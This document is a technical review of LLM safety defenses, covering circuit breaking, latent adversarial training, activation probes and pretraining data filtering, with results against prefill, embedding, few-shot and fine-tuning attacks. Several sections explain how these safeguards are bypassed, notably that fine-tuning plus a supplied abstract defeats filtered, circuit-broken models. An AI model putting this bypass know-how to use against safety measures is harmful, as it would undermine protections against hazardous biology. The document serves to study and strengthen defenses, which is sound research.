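A model's representations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the original vector for a harmful text is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. If training leaves the vector unchanged, the loss is $25/25 = 1$. If the new vector is $(4,3)$, it has turned by only about 16 degrees, and the loss falls only slightly, to $(12+12)/25 = 0.96$. If the new vector is $(-4,3)$, it is at right angles to the original, and the loss is $(-12+12)/25 = 0$.

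The retain loss works in the opposite direction. For a retain-set text, it is the distance between the new vector and the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_w(x)-h_0(x)\|_2.$$

This loss is necessary because all texts pass through the same weights, so a change that turns the vectors of harmful texts tends to turn those of harmless texts too. The table gives both losses for the same movements, and its last column shows the penalty if $(3,4)$ were instead the original vector of a retain-set text.

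| New vector | Rerouting loss (forget set) | Retain loss (retain set) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | 0 | 10 |

The last row shows the effect of the cutoff. Without it, the loss for $(-3,-4)$ would be −1, and training would keep pushing the vector past the right angle until it pointed backward. With the cutoff, turning the vector beyond 90 degrees doesn't lower the loss any further. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that a related method, RepBend, has a loss with no lower limit, so developers have to stop training at some point or the loss would keep falling forever.

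The same paper proves that the RR objective is a special case of a triplet loss, a standard way to train a vector to be closer to one reference point than to another. In RR, one of the two distances is always zero, so the formula depends only on the original vector and doesn't specify where a harmful representation should end up. Representations have thousands of dimensions, so a huge number of directions are at right angles to the original, and training can settle on any of them.

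### The changing balance between the losses

The total loss at training step $t$ out of $T$ is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, with weights

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so at the first of the 150 steps the rerouting loss has a weight of about 9.97 and the retain loss 0.03. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the last step both are 5. Training first focuses on disrupting the harmful representations, then increasingly on repairing the damage to everything else. The rerouting weight never drops below half its initial value, so the repairs cannot simply undo the disruption.

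### How RR differs from refusal training and RMU

Refusal training makes a refusal more likely and a harmful reply less likely, but it doesn't remove the internal states that produce the harmful reply. If an attacker bypasses the first few words of the refusal, the model can still give that reply. Zou and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker write the beginning of the model's answer. The refusal-trained Llama-3-8B completed 84.9% of the harmful requests, and the same model after RR completed 3.3%.

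RR doesn't train the model to give any particular answer, and a model whose representations have been rerouted usually produces meaningless text, sometimes after a few coherent words. This also happens when a user triggers the circuit breaker by accident. Zou and colleagues mention that one could instead steer harmful representations toward a refusal, or toward the token that ends the answer, but they left both ideas for later work.

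Zou and colleagues tried replacing RR's cosine loss with the RMU loss, which uses a fixed random target. On Llama-3-8B, training failed to converge. On Mistral-7B, it converged and produced a lower ASR than RR (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10 (7.1 against 7.5). Another variant, which used a new random vector with positive entries at each step, worked on Llama but left the ASR at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for RR. The cosine loss therefore trained more stably and gave a better trade-off with ordinary quality, but it did not always produce a lower ASR.

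RR and RMU may also change the model's representations in similar ways. RR's loss does not depend on the length of the representation vectors, but Zou and colleagues observed that harmful representations often became much longer after rerouting, an effect that RMU is designed to produce.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested both models on harmful requests from HarmBench, without any attack and under nine kinds of attack. The average in the table covers all ten conditions. An input embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before the first layer, and normally only an attacker with the weights can alter it. The last row gives the share of 500 harmless requests that each model refused, counting incoherent output after RR as a refusal.

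| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| ASR, attacker starts the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| ASR, attacker alters input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

These results were striking in mid-2024. By comparison, a version of Mistral-7B with conventional adversarial training, which trains a model to resist known attacks, had an average ASR of 31.7% and an MT-Bench score of only 6.00. But the two models are now long out of date, the tests covered only single-turn conversations, and researchers who designed attacks around the defense later succeeded much more often.

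The claim that RR barely affects ordinary use also needs some qualification. Refusals of harmless requests nearly tripled on Llama, although the rate stayed well below the 20.6% that Zou and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Opus. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the publicly released circuit-breaker model scores unusually high on MT-Bench, so its experiments use a retrained version. If something other than RR raised the released model's score, the near-perfect match with the original model is weaker evidence that RR preserves performance.

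Protection depends on which harms the forget set includes. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within the category a model had trained on and weaker in distant ones. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Protection spread more evenly across categories on Mistral. A developer who wants to block hazardous biology should therefore include biology in the forget set rather than rely on general harmful requests to cover it.

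They also tested agents, which are models that act by calling software functions. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and added examples of harmful function calls to the training data. When asked directly, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 58% of the requests, and the RR version with 8%. When the software forced the model to begin its answer with a function name, the rates were 82% and 14%. Telling the original model in its prompt to behave safely helped much less, with rates of 29% and 78%. RR slightly raised the score on a standard test of harmless function calls, from 74.8 to 76.0. These results are little evidence about how a model would treat dangerous text returned by a function, because the danger in this test lay in the calls the model made.

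### Reading representations with a probe

If harmful content has a recognizable representation, a developer could detect it with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same forget and retain sets, using the activations for each token of the response. If the probe flagged any token, the software stopped the model and replaced its answer with a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probes would interrupt harmless conversations about as often as RR did.

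Across five test conditions, the average ASR on Llama-3-8B fell from 32.6% without a defense to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral-7B, it fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the neural-network probe, and 11.2% with RR. The neural-network probe did slightly better than RR against two of the attacks on Mistral. However, the probes had an easier test, because nobody optimized an attack against them.

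*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a full language model used as a classifier, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to the language model reduced errors.

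Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, a weakness that matters for supplied documents. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a brief harmful passage among thousands of harmless words barely changes the result, so they designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text. These did better on long prompts, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

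For a provider running its own model, a probe has clear advantages over RR. It doesn't change the weights, it can trigger a proper refusal message, and the provider can replace it in an afternoon. On an open-weight model, anyone running the model can remove the probe, as they can any other filter. Zou and colleagues suggest using both together, because a probe can also detect when a circuit breaker has fired, which lets the provider tell the user what happened.

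### Latent adversarial training

Representation rerouting (RR) moves the representations that the developer's examples produce. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches beyond these for activations that would make the model misbehave, and trains the model to behave well despite them.

Ordinary adversarial training finds a prompt that makes the model fail, trains the model to handle it, and repeats. There are far too many prompts to search, and because a prompt consists of separate tokens, an optimizer cannot improve it by small continuous steps. Activations are continuous, and in the later layers they represent concepts more compactly than the text does. Casper, Schulze and colleagues reasoned in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) that a failure might be easier to find in the activations, even if nobody knew which prompt would cause it.

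Split the model into two parts. The first, $f_w$, turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations at some layer, and the second, $g_w$, turns those activations into an answer. LAT adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ between them:

$$\min_w \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_w(f_w(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big).$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation that makes the desired answer $y_i$ as unlikely as possible. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that answer likely despite the perturbation. The limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's size is essential because a large enough perturbation could replace the prompt's activations with anything.

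Many perturbed activations do not correspond to any real prompt, which Casper and colleagues accept because a wider search might catch failures that testers have missed. They do not aim to stop an attacker who edits activations directly. In their experiments on images and text, latent adversarial training usually balanced robustness and ordinary performance better than adversarial training on inputs. In some configurations, though, both methods strengthened a hidden trigger they were supposed to remove.

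### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful answer

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) describes targeted LAT, which pushes the model toward a particular bad answer, whereas the formula above only pushes it away from a good one.

Suppose a developer wants a model to keep a fictional restaurant's sauce recipe secret. The prompt $x_i$ asks for the recipe, the desired answer $y_i$ is a refusal, and the undesired answer $\tilde{y}_i$ is the recipe. The inner optimization holds the weights fixed and finds

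$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \Big[-\log P_w(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i,\delta) - \log\big(1-P_w(y_i \mid x_i,\delta)\big)\Big].$$

This makes the recipe likely and the refusal unlikely. The outer optimization then holds the perturbation fixed and changes the weights to minimize the same expression with the two answers swapped:

$$\min_w \sum_i \Big[-\log P_w(y_i \mid x_i,\delta_i^*) - \log\big(1-P_w(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i,\delta_i^*)\big)\Big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}.$$

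For example, a perturbation might lower the probability of the refusal to 0.20 and raise that of the recipe to 0.70. The bracketed loss is then $-\ln 0.20 - \ln 0.30$, or about 2.8. If a change to the weights raises the refusal's probability to 0.90 and lowers the recipe's to 0.05 under the same perturbation, the loss falls to about 0.16. The search for a perturbation then starts again, because the old one may no longer be the most damaging.

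The benign term serves the same purpose as the retain loss in RR. It either trains the model on ordinary conversations or penalizes it for answering them differently from the original model, with no perturbation in either case.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's activations, at four layers spread evenly through the model, with a separate size limit at each layer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) ran its version of LAT for 500 training steps with rank-64 adapters, using 16 optimization steps to find each perturbation and limiting the perturbation's length to 6.0.

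### What LAT achieved, and at what cost

On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and with similar perturbations of the input embeddings. When the attacker wrote the beginning of the answer, the attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the full combination. When another model repeatedly rephrased the request, the success rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%, respectively. The full combination lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged.

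These rates can't be compared with those for RR because they come from a different automatic grader. With HarmBench's grader, the original model's rate for the first attack is 72.9% instead of 48.8%. The Llama-3 comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of LAT from that of perturbing the embeddings. Another test supports the targeted form. When the search only pushed the model away from refusing, without aiming at a harmful answer, the trained model was much more vulnerable to two of the attacks and about as robust, or slightly less robust, against most of the others.

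The combination needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, while an established method that generates attack prompts during training needed 6,558 times as much. But LAT is hard to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, and they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) adds that LAT needs more than 150,000 training examples and sometimes severely reduces a model's ordinary usefulness.

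Researchers are still unsure what LAT changes inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped it would remove the mechanisms behind harmful behavior, and wrote that their results supported this idea without confirming it. Abbas and Petrova found that LAT concentrated Llama 2 7B's refusal behavior in fewer directions. This made refusal harder to disable with a refusal direction taken from a different model, but easier to disable with the model's own. Finding the model's own direction requires access to its activations, which anyone who has downloaded the weights has.

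### Combining LAT with circuit breaking

LAT specifies where in activation space to train, while the loss can come from another method. Sheshadri and colleagues showed this with RMU. They added a perturbation to the forget-set representation before measuring its distance from the random target, so the forget loss for each token became

$$\left\|h_w(t)+\delta - c\,u\right\|^2.$$

The inner optimization chose $\delta$ to help the model predict the forget-set text, so RMU had to scramble the representation despite $\delta$. Adding this step to RMU lowered accuracy on the computer-security questions of the WMDP benchmark from 28.4% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

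RR trains the model on the exact activations that the forget set produces. An unusual prompt might produce slightly different activations, where the disruption is weaker, so adding LAT extends the training to nearby activations. O'Brien and colleagues used this combination as one of the defenses for their filtered biology models. They computed the rerouting loss and perturbed the activations at the same six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30, and took four optimization steps to find each perturbation.

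Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) to circuit breaking made little difference overall, although the combination tended to be more resistant to some attacks made through the prompt. The adversary's search during training was only four steps long. A stronger adversary might have made more difference, but it would also have required more compute.

### Why either method might act on supplied text

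Neither formula has a variable for the source of information. RR turns the representation of a harmful text away from its original direction. If a passage in a document produces nearly the same representation as the same facts recalled from training, the circuit breaker should activate in both cases. This is a hypothesis that the original experiments did not test with supplied documents.

Representation rerouting (RR) may also work on harmful text that the model reads but does not write. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's words in each example as well as to the model's answer, so the model learned to disrupt its representations of both. They also compared the representations in Llama-3-8B with and without RR for a harmful answer whose opening they had written themselves. From layer 10 onward, the representations diverged while the model was still reading that opening.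 On Mistral, a slightly altered version of the opening did not trigger the disruption until the model started to write, so reading harmful text does not always trigger it.

For LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the model's activations on the prompt, where a supplied document would also be, and optimized the perturbations to make the model give the harmful answer. In the sauce example, the perturbations would push the prompt's activations toward producing the recipe, much as pasting in the recipe would. A model that still refuses under these conditions has had some practice at not using an answer it has been given.

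One experiment comes close to testing whether latent adversarial training (LAT) stops a model from using material in its prompt. Researchers trained a model to forget Harry Potter, put a summary of the series in the prompt, and measured how familiar the model seemed with the books. The familiarity score was 0.039 with LAT, compared with 0.116 without it and 0.575 for the original model. But the score counted only details missing from the prompt, so it measured whether suppressed knowledge returned, not whether the model used the summary. A version of LAT with differently shaped perturbations lowered the score only slightly, from 0.130 to 0.119.

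There is also some evidence that the source of information matters. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave four small models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as a claim that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan. A classifier could then predict from a model's activations whether it would answer from the prompt or from memory, with accuracy of up to 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. A supplied fact and a remembered one are therefore not identical inside the model. This does not refute the hypothesis, because activations could record the source in some directions and the content in others.

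The surrounding text can also change how a model represents the same content. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in the Gemma 3 model that separated true answers from false ones, then replayed conversations in which the model seemed to make strange claims about itself, such as that it was a god. By the end, true and false answers on the conversation's topic had swapped positions along that direction, while representations of unrelated facts stayed roughly the same. The effect was much weaker when the text was explicitly presented as a story, and a retrieved document may be more like a story than a role-play. Still, a circuit breaker trained on short exchanges might miss the same content after a long conversation.

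The form of the training data could also limit the effect. Zou and colleagues trained on short requests and answers, but a search tool might return the abstract of a research paper, which covers similar facts in a very different style. In their experiments, protection weakened as the test material became less similar to the forget set, so a model might scramble harmful instructions and still understand the paper they are based on.

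Closed-book and open-book questions can test the hypothesis that circuit breaking responds to content regardless of its source. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained with circuit breaking should answer hazardous biology questions badly even when given a passage that contains the answer, and should still read passages on other subjects normally.

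## What happens when circuit breaking is added to a model trained on filtered data?

Circuit breaking can stop a filtered model from answering questions about hazardous biology even when the prompt contains the answer, but the protection fails once someone fine-tunes the model. O'Brien and colleagues found this in the most direct experiment so far on text supplied in the prompt. They released the paper in August 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

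### The models and the filters

Developers who filter training data rarely train a second model on unfiltered data for comparison, so the effects of filtering are usually hard to determine. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models from scratch with identical settings. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, copies the architecture of Pythia, an older open research model, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The other 50 billion, used in a second phase called annealing, were half web text and half more specialized material, mostly scientific papers, instruction-style text and Wikipedia. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models repeated a little of it to reach the same total.

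Another language model extracted the roughly 6,000 terms in the keyword list from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The "strong" filter removed every document flagged by the list, or 8.42% of the main-phase data and 9.36% of the annealing data. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but during annealing a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them, so only 4.96% of the data was removed. The filters are more similar than their names suggest, since they differ only during annealing, the last 50 billion tokens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

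O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the finished models, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT). They chose these methods because an earlier comparison had found circuit breaking to be the best available method for resisting tampering. They also applied both versions to the unfiltered model, so readers can separate the effect of filtering from that of circuit breaking, at least on closed-book questions.

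### Closed-book scores

EleutherAI, the research group that released the 18 models, published closed-book scores for 15 of them, and the table shows nine of those. The first two columns of scores are for the two stricter subsets of WMDP-Bio. In the second subset, the model isn't shown the alternative answers. Guessing would score 25% on both. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage, which requires using the whole passage.

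| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 47.1% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 45.8% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 54.9% | 51.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 55.8% | 54.1% |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
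| Weak filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 30.0% | 23.9% | 43.5% | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% | 47.3% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 56.2% | 52.8% |

The unfiltered model didn't know much biology. If it either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the four options, its score of 43% means it knew about 24% of the answers. By the same estimate, the weak filter cut this to 12%. When the model could not compare the options, it scored close to chance, so some of the remaining 12% is probably skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

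O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtered models do badly because they have seen fewer multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both models' scores rose by about 2 percentage points, so the gap stayed about the same.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model lowered the multiple-choice score by 4 to 10 points. It made no clear difference when the experimenters scored the answers separately, because filtering had already lowered those scores to about chance. With about 1,000 questions in each subset, sampling error alone is around 1.5 points per score, so small differences in the table mean little.

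On closed-book questions with no attack, the unfiltered model with circuit breaking and LAT scored about as low as any of the models that combined filtering with circuit breaking. Filtering therefore added nothing measurable to that defense in this setting, but it does help when someone attacks the model.

The defenses had little effect on most of the models' general ability. However, the strongly filtered model with circuit breaking alone lost almost 8 points on HellaSwag and almost 4 on MMLU. The version with LAT kept its HellaSwag score and lost about 1 point on MMLU. LAT may have made the training gentler, but with only one model per combination, the settings could also explain the difference. EleutherAI's average over four general tests is higher for the weakly filtered model than for the unfiltered one, mostly because the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score dropped from 63% to 47% during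 annealing. The higher average therefore doesn't show that filtering improves a model.

### What happened when the prompt contained the answer

Each model answered the 1,000 questions about biology abstracts both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book). O'Brien and colleagues published the results as a chart without exact accuracies, so only the direction and rough size of the effects are known.

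Filtering removed almost a tenth of the training documents, and the filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract. When given the abstract, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap exists because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with knowledge from its training. For simple lookup, the result confirms the argument of Shumailov and colleagues that a model without dangerous knowledge can use it as soon as someone supplies it.

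The filtered models with circuit breaking did much worse on the same questions. They often failed to pick the right answer even though they had the abstract, which was supposed to make the question trivial. This supports the hypothesis that circuit breaking responds to a text's topic, regardless of where the information came from. A model that never learned the material has no memory of it to disrupt, so circuit breaking must have interfered with its use of the abstract.

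A general loss of reading ability could produce the same result, but the published scores partly rule that out. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to follow a whole passage, adding circuit breaking to the filtered models changed the scores by less than half a point, and adding it together with LAT raised them. The models could therefore still read ordinary text. The evidence is weaker for harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that the combined models did about as well as the filtered ones on school and college biology questions, but those questions came without passages. A better control would give the models an abstract about a harmless topic such as photosynthesis and ask what the study found. If the circuit-broken models failed that too, the defense would be blocking biology in general, including for students who need help with a textbook.

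The chart also has no bar for an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, so it doesn't show whether filtering helped at all with the open-book questions. The result may be due entirely to circuit breaking. The chart combines circuit breaking with and without LAT in a single bar, so it doesn't show whether LAT made a difference on supplied text.

Circuit breaking conflicts with a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues to connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only, because a circuit-broken model would not be able to use the database. A company that runs its own model would have to keep a second copy without the circuit breaker. This would require little extra training, since circuit breaking is a short round at the end. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests training the removed material back into the model instead, which it describes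 as reasonably efficient for a developer, though it would still take an adversary a lot of compute.

### Fine-tuning followed by a passage

None of the models resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the weights and then supplied the abstract. The models that combined data filtering with circuit breaking had failed the open-book test before fine-tuning but did well on it afterward.

To answer a question correctly, a model needs the relevant fact, in its weights or its context, and must be able to use it. Filtering keeps the fact out of the weights, and circuit breaking disrupts the model's use of it. An attacker can get around filtering by supplying a passage that contains the fact, and can remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning the model. Doing both meets both requirements.

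Filtering withstands fine-tuning better than circuit breaking does, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing facts, which takes a lot of text. That durability doesn't help when a passage in the prompt already contains the facts, because fine-tuning then only has to stop the disruption caused by circuit breaking. In other tests by O'Brien and colleagues, even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly stopped it.

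O'Brien and colleagues describe combining filtering with circuit breaking as defense in depth, which means using several safeguards in case one fails. This works best when each safeguard can stop the same threat on its own. Filtering cannot stop a model from using a supplied passage, so circuit breaking is the combined model's only defense against that threat. Calling the two defenses complementary is fair when an attacker uses one method at a time, but misleading when the attacker has downloaded the model and can use both methods.

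*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) suggests why circuit breaking may be so easy to undo. It presents a method for detecting knowledge that a model has but doesn't reveal. On a circuit-broken model built by other researchers, the method's recognition score was 0.90, compared with about 0.30 for items the model did not know. The model still had the knowledge, and circuit breaking had only kept it from using that knowledge to answer. After the unlearning method RMU, by contrast, one model's score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown items. This is better evidence that RMU actually removes knowledge than most earlier experiments gave, though the score fell only partway in some other models and subjects.

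These tests concerned knowledge stored in the model's weights. If circuit breaking affects a supplied passage the same way, the model still takes in the passage's content, and fine-tuning only has to restore its ability to use that content in an answer. That would explain the result of the combined attack, but nobody seems to have looked for a supplied passage's content inside a circuit-broken model.

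The combined attack matters much less when a provider keeps the weights and doesn't offer fine-tuning. Users can then supply a passage but cannot remove the circuit breaker, so the protection in the open-book test remains relevant. For an open-weight model, circuit breaking protects mainly against people who run the model as downloaded, who may include many careless or unskilled users. However, because harmless fine-tuning also undoes circuit breaking, a company that adapts the model to its own documents could accidentally remove the protection and then pass the model on to others.

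### What the combination gained against other attacks

O'Brien and colleagues also tested a few-shot attack, in which the prompt contains example questions with their correct answers, followed by a new question without its answer. Filtered models resisted this attack better than the unfiltered model but not as well as models with circuit breaking alone. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them as resistant as the models with circuit breaking alone.

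This result concerns few-shot examples, which differ from supplied text even though the attacker adds biology to the prompt in both cases. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give and may bring out knowledge it already has, but they don't contain the answer to the new question. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), models treated with RMU and several other unlearning methods mostly stayed between 24% and 28%, close to guessing, when the prompt contained related questions and answers. Only models treated with ELM generally showed more knowledge as the number of examples grew. A model can pass this kind of test and still answer correctly when given the relevant abstract, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did.

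In a latent-space attack, someone with the weights alters the model's activations while it reads the prompt. These attacks raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but did not work when the experimenters scored each answer separately, without showing the model the options. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacks may have taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain the difference. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted the attacks better than models with filtering alone.

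The combination gained little or nothing elsewhere:

- Against a prompt that an automatic search had optimized to draw out correct answers, filtering alone already did better than circuit breaking alone on average. Adding circuit breaking left the results about the same.
- Against fine-tuning on biology papers, O'Brien and colleagues report that adding circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements". Nearly all of the resistance came from filtering.
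- Against fine-tuning followed by a passage, both the filtered and the combined models failed.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that combining filtering with circuit breaking resists attacks better than either defense alone. This is true of the set of attacks taken as a whole, because the two defenses fail against different attacks. For any one attack, the better defense usually provides most of the benefit.

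### False documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in the forget set twice, once with errors that a non-expert would not notice and once with radical changes that repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. They then mixed each version into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

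The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test but otherwise gave no improvement over filtering, and they often raised the biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions, and that errors produced one paper at a time did not form a coherent false belief. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic successfully implanted false beliefs, so the failure may be due to how these documents were written. Even if the method worked, the model would still be vulnerable to supplied text, because it could read a passage that corrects its false beliefs.

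### Small models and multiple-choice answers

The models are useful for research but very different from those people use. EleutherAI notes that they have had no chat training, do not follow instructions and often produce repetitive text. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary 2024 chat model of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50%, to keep the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments.

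A stronger model could change the result in either direction. Its richer representations of biology might give circuit breaking a clearer target, but it would also be better at working out an answer from partial or indirect evidence, so the disruption might have to be more thorough. A developer would also normally use chat training to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could weaken a circuit breaker already in place, as harmless fine-tuning did.

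In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters on harmful requests. Other researchers had trained one of the models on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Filtering hardly helped against fine-tuning and made the model more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, while circuit breaking was effective with or without latent adversarial training (LAT). They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. The experiment suggests that circuit breaking can work in small chat models, but it did not include passages supplied in the context.

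Multiple-choice scores also don't measure what the model would write for a real user, and an attacker wants the written explanation. Circuit breaking might work better on written answers than the test suggests, because a long answer gives it many chances to interrupt. It could also work worse, if the model copied the useful sentences from the passage before its output was disrupted.

Biology may also be an unusually favorable subject for this defense. Its specialized vocabulary makes hazardous papers easier to identify with a keyword list, and probably with a circuit breaker. In computer security, the same code can be used to attack a system or to test it, and the text may look identical in both cases. A single experiment on biology cannot show how well the defense transfers to other subjects.

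### Easy passages, long documents and several steps

Every abstract in the test states the answer outright. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search tool that always finds exactly the right passage, with no noisy, misleading or contradictory text around it. The test is therefore close to a best case for someone attacking a filtered model without circuit breaking, and it provides little evidence of how well such a model would handle the messy results of a real search.

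It is less clear whether the open-book test is hard or easy for circuit breaking. It is hard because the model only has to find a sentence and match it to an option, and a defense that prevents this should also prevent tasks that require the same passage and more reasoning. But the abstracts are openly about hazardous biology, which gives the circuit breaker a very clear signal. A user could instead supply a general textbook chapter that does not look dangerous and ask the model to apply it to a particular problem. Any harmful content would then appear only in the model's reasoning. The open-book test has no such questions, although they are closer to the uses in which a model adds most to what a person could find alone.

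The open-book test doesn't show how circuit breaking would work on long documents, because each prompt contained only one abstract and a question about it. The models also trained on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words, which is enough for an abstract but usually not for a full research paper. In a longer document, a circuit breaker might miss a hazardous paragraph among fifty harmless pages, as classifiers that read a model's activations have done when trained only on short prompts. It might also detect the paragraph but ruin the answer to an innocent question about another part of the document.

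Agents raise a further problem because they search, read and reason over many steps. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) scored language models for biosecurity risk on mutation-design tasks. The average score rose from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 when the models used tools over several rounds, and models with lower initial scores tended to gain more. Part of that pattern is probably statistical, since a model with an unusually low first score has more room to rise. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a model with poor closed-book knowledge will remain harmless once it has tools.

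An agent task with more steps gives a circuit breaker more chances to fire, which helps the defense if one interruption ruins the whole task. But the software running the agent can often retry a failed step or pass it to another model, in which case the interruption only causes a delay. Many steps may also be harmless by themselves and so not trigger the circuit breaker. Results on 1,000 single questions are not enough to predict reliably how these effects balance.

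### Work since the experiment

Research in 2026 has extended the filtering half of the experiment much more than the supplied-text half. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in models that process protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The paper also cites an encouraging result from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as language models grew, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

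If that trend continues, filtering will leave large models with less knowledge of hazardous topics relative to unfiltered ones. They may not be safer when someone supplies that knowledge, though, because larger models are generally also better at understanding the text they are given. The gap between closed-book and open-book scores could therefore widen with scale, which would make a defense against supplied text more important.

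Other work has focused on changes to the weights. In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge during training to make it harder to restore by fine-tuning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) used two of O'Brien and colleagues' models to question how firmly anyone can certify tamper resistance. Shilov and colleagues, who remove knowledge by deleting selected weights, worked with models of at most 254 million parameters, too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

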